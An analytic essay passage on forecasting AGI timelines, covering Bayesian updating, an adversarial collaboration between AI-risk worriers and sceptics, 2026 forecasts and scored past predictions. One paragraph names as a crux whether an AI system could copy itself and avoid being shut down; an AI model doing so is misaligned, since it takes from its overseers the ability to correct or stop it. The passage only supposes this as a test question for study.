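When a language model does something impressive, people conclude that it is more intelligent than they thought. He argues that they miss a second update, because they should also conclude that the task takes less intelligence than they thought. Suppose a generally intelligent system would pass a certain exam 90% of the time. If a system without general intelligence would pass 10% of the time, a pass favours general intelligence by 9 to 1, or 3.2 bits. If it would pass 80% of the time, a pass provides less than 0.2 bits of evidence. Seeing a model pass and then do badly on a simple variation of the same questions is a reason to move the estimated pass rate for systems without general intelligence from 10% towards 80%. As with the doctors and the swapped labels, the meaning of the result depends on something other than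 the hypothesis.

Demski accepts much of this, which is one reason his forecast has two scenarios. Present methods are sufficient and AGI comes soon in one scenario, but not in the other. The growth in spending on computation can't continue much past 2030 without something extreme happening, so if AGI hasn't come by then, the probability he gives it for each year drops sharply.

This makes "not yet" far more informative for him than it is in Davidson's model. Suppose, for illustration, that he gave 60% to the first scenario, with an 80% chance of AGI by 2030, and 40% to the second, with a 5% chance, which makes the overall chance 50%. If 2030 came without AGI, the probability that the present methods suffice would fall from 60% to 24%, an update of more than two bits. The update is large because a confident short timeline gives a low probability to those years passing without AGI. The same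 few years would have almost no effect in Davidson's model.

Demski admits that over the previous few years his median AI timeline was decades when he had been talking to Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years when he had been talking to Kokotajlo. If talking to someone can move a forecast that far, the forecaster has not settled on a prior, and a sensitivity analysis would be more honest than either figure.

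Some of the evidence in the dialogue is already out of date. Demski's examples of bad mathematical reasoning came partly from models without training in long reasoning, and in July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Halstead mentions preliminary results in which Opus 5, one of Anthropic's newer models, matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers that involved judging which research ideas would work. He takes these results as a reason to expect automated coding sooner. They also weaken Benson-Tilsen's third step, though he could answer that picking the best of several ideas is a different skill from coming up with one.

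### What eight weeks of argument changed

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to study this sort of disagreement under better conditions. Its 2024 report "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk" is about the risk of catastrophe, but timelines turned out to be part of the dispute. According to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the institute recruited eleven specialists who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics. Two of the sceptics were also specialists, and the other nine were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The participants read, wrote and talked to one another for eight weeks in 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

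| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Distance between the groups, in bits | 8.4 | 7.7 |

Even this small change did not come entirely from the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the new attention to AI from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

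Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of their disagreement. Both groups also expected powerful AI this century, giving around a 90% chance that AI will exceed people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But when the organizers asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes, and the worried group from what happened to large animals when humans arrived. Both are reasonable ways to build a prior, and AI resembles the past cases in each to some extent.

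Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, the answer should reduce the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. *Risk Analysis* later published the work as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

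Twenty-two people are too few to say much about experts in general, and staff of the project's funder helped choose the worried group. The participants were also selected for their extreme disagreement, so they were probably harder to bring together than most. Even so, the study makes it hard to believe that more patient discussion alone would resolve the disagreement. Questions that mattered to one group often mattered little to the other, and the much-debated near-term economic effects of AI were not strong cruxes for either.

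Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that nobody can say how another person should update on an event without knowing what that person expected. When a new model does well, people with short timelines often ask why sceptics haven't updated. A sceptic who expected steady gains on tests, but doubts that they lead to much else, has no reason to update, while one who expected the gains to stop does. Even if these two sceptics started with the same timeline, the result can reasonably lead them to different ones, as in accounts of rational polarization.

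The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a different failure in a 2023 essay on predictable updating. Many people expect to worry more about AI once they have seen more capable systems. But a forecaster's present probability should already equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later, so if she can predict the direction in which hers will change, she should adjust it now.

A series of revisions in the same direction, unlike a single revision, is therefore a warning sign. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports, for example, that Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 early in 2026. His timelines had grown longer during the previous year, so his revisions have at least gone in both directions.

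### Forecasts in 2026

The forecasts that people now publish seem to be twenty years apart, but they are not about the same event.

| Source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| The Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
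| The Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |

Automated Coder concerns one kind of work at one company. The definition of AGI for the Institute's panel requires a system that is on sale, outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on nearly all their non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as they do. A footnote to the same survey describes a harder target, a system that beats the best human performance on most such tasks. A majority of the panel must also agree that the standard has been met, which could happen well after a system meets it. The dates of 2050 and 2047 are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Allowing for the 20% chance that it does not, the experts' figures imply a 50% chance of AGI by about 2057.

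The AI Futures forecasts are conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Other forecasters add physical requirements. In a long-running question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, a general AI system must also be able to assemble a model car, so a system could meet the Institute's definition but not that one.

Definitions do not explain the whole difference, because the two sides also differ on METR's measure, which the panel was asked about. The median expert expected an AI model to succeed on 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings from Mythos Preview's horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. A model would reach it around the end of 2026 if the horizon doubles every four months, and in early 2027 if it doubles every seven.

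When the survey opened in April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published the Mythos result on 8 May, before the survey closed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the result was already within the range that experts and superforecasters predicted for the end of the year.

Older predictions were wrong in the same direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 specialists and superforecasters. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have since resolved, including four on AI. Three of the AI questions were about tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts, and the fourth was about the Olympiad.

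| Probability given to what happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both the specialists and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. Summing the log losses over the four results gives the specialists a six-bit advantage. The true figure is lower, because all four results came from the same advances in language models, so someone who missed one was likely to miss the rest.

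But progress does not always outrun forecasts. The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Over all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a formula that continued the existing trend. Accuracy on these questions had no clear relation to people's estimates of existential risk, so the results do not show whose long-term views to trust.

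Kokotajlo and colleagues have been grading their own scenario, *AI 2027*, and find that the world has moved at 70% to 90% of its pace, depending on the measures they include. At 75%, Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. They got some things wrong. For example, they predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and they misjudged how prominent AI would be in public opinion. A scenario that is right about the speed of the early stages may still be wrong about the later ones, in which AI speeds up its own development and about which people disagree most.

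Some observations in the next few years should distinguish between the rival views better than another benchmark record would. Kokotajlo's figures imply that by August 2027, software engineers at the leading companies should be working about six times as fast with AI as without it. If a careful study then finds that they work only twice as fast, his forecast will need a large revision. Present estimates of this speedup range from a factor of 1.04 to a factor of 4, so the two sides would first have to agree on how to measure it.

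In the Institute's tournament, specialists gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, that is 3.2 bits of evidence in the specialists' favour. If he doesn't, that is only 0.1 bits in the superforecasters' favour, since both groups expected that outcome. For Demski, though, reaching 2030 without dramatic changes would count heavily against the present methods.

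Benson-Tilsen expects AI systems to keep mastering new tasks, so further successes of that kind will not change his view. If an AI system came up with its own deep new idea, the kind he thinks most researchers never have, that would contradict what he expects from present methods. This could happen long before anyone agreed that AGI had arrived.
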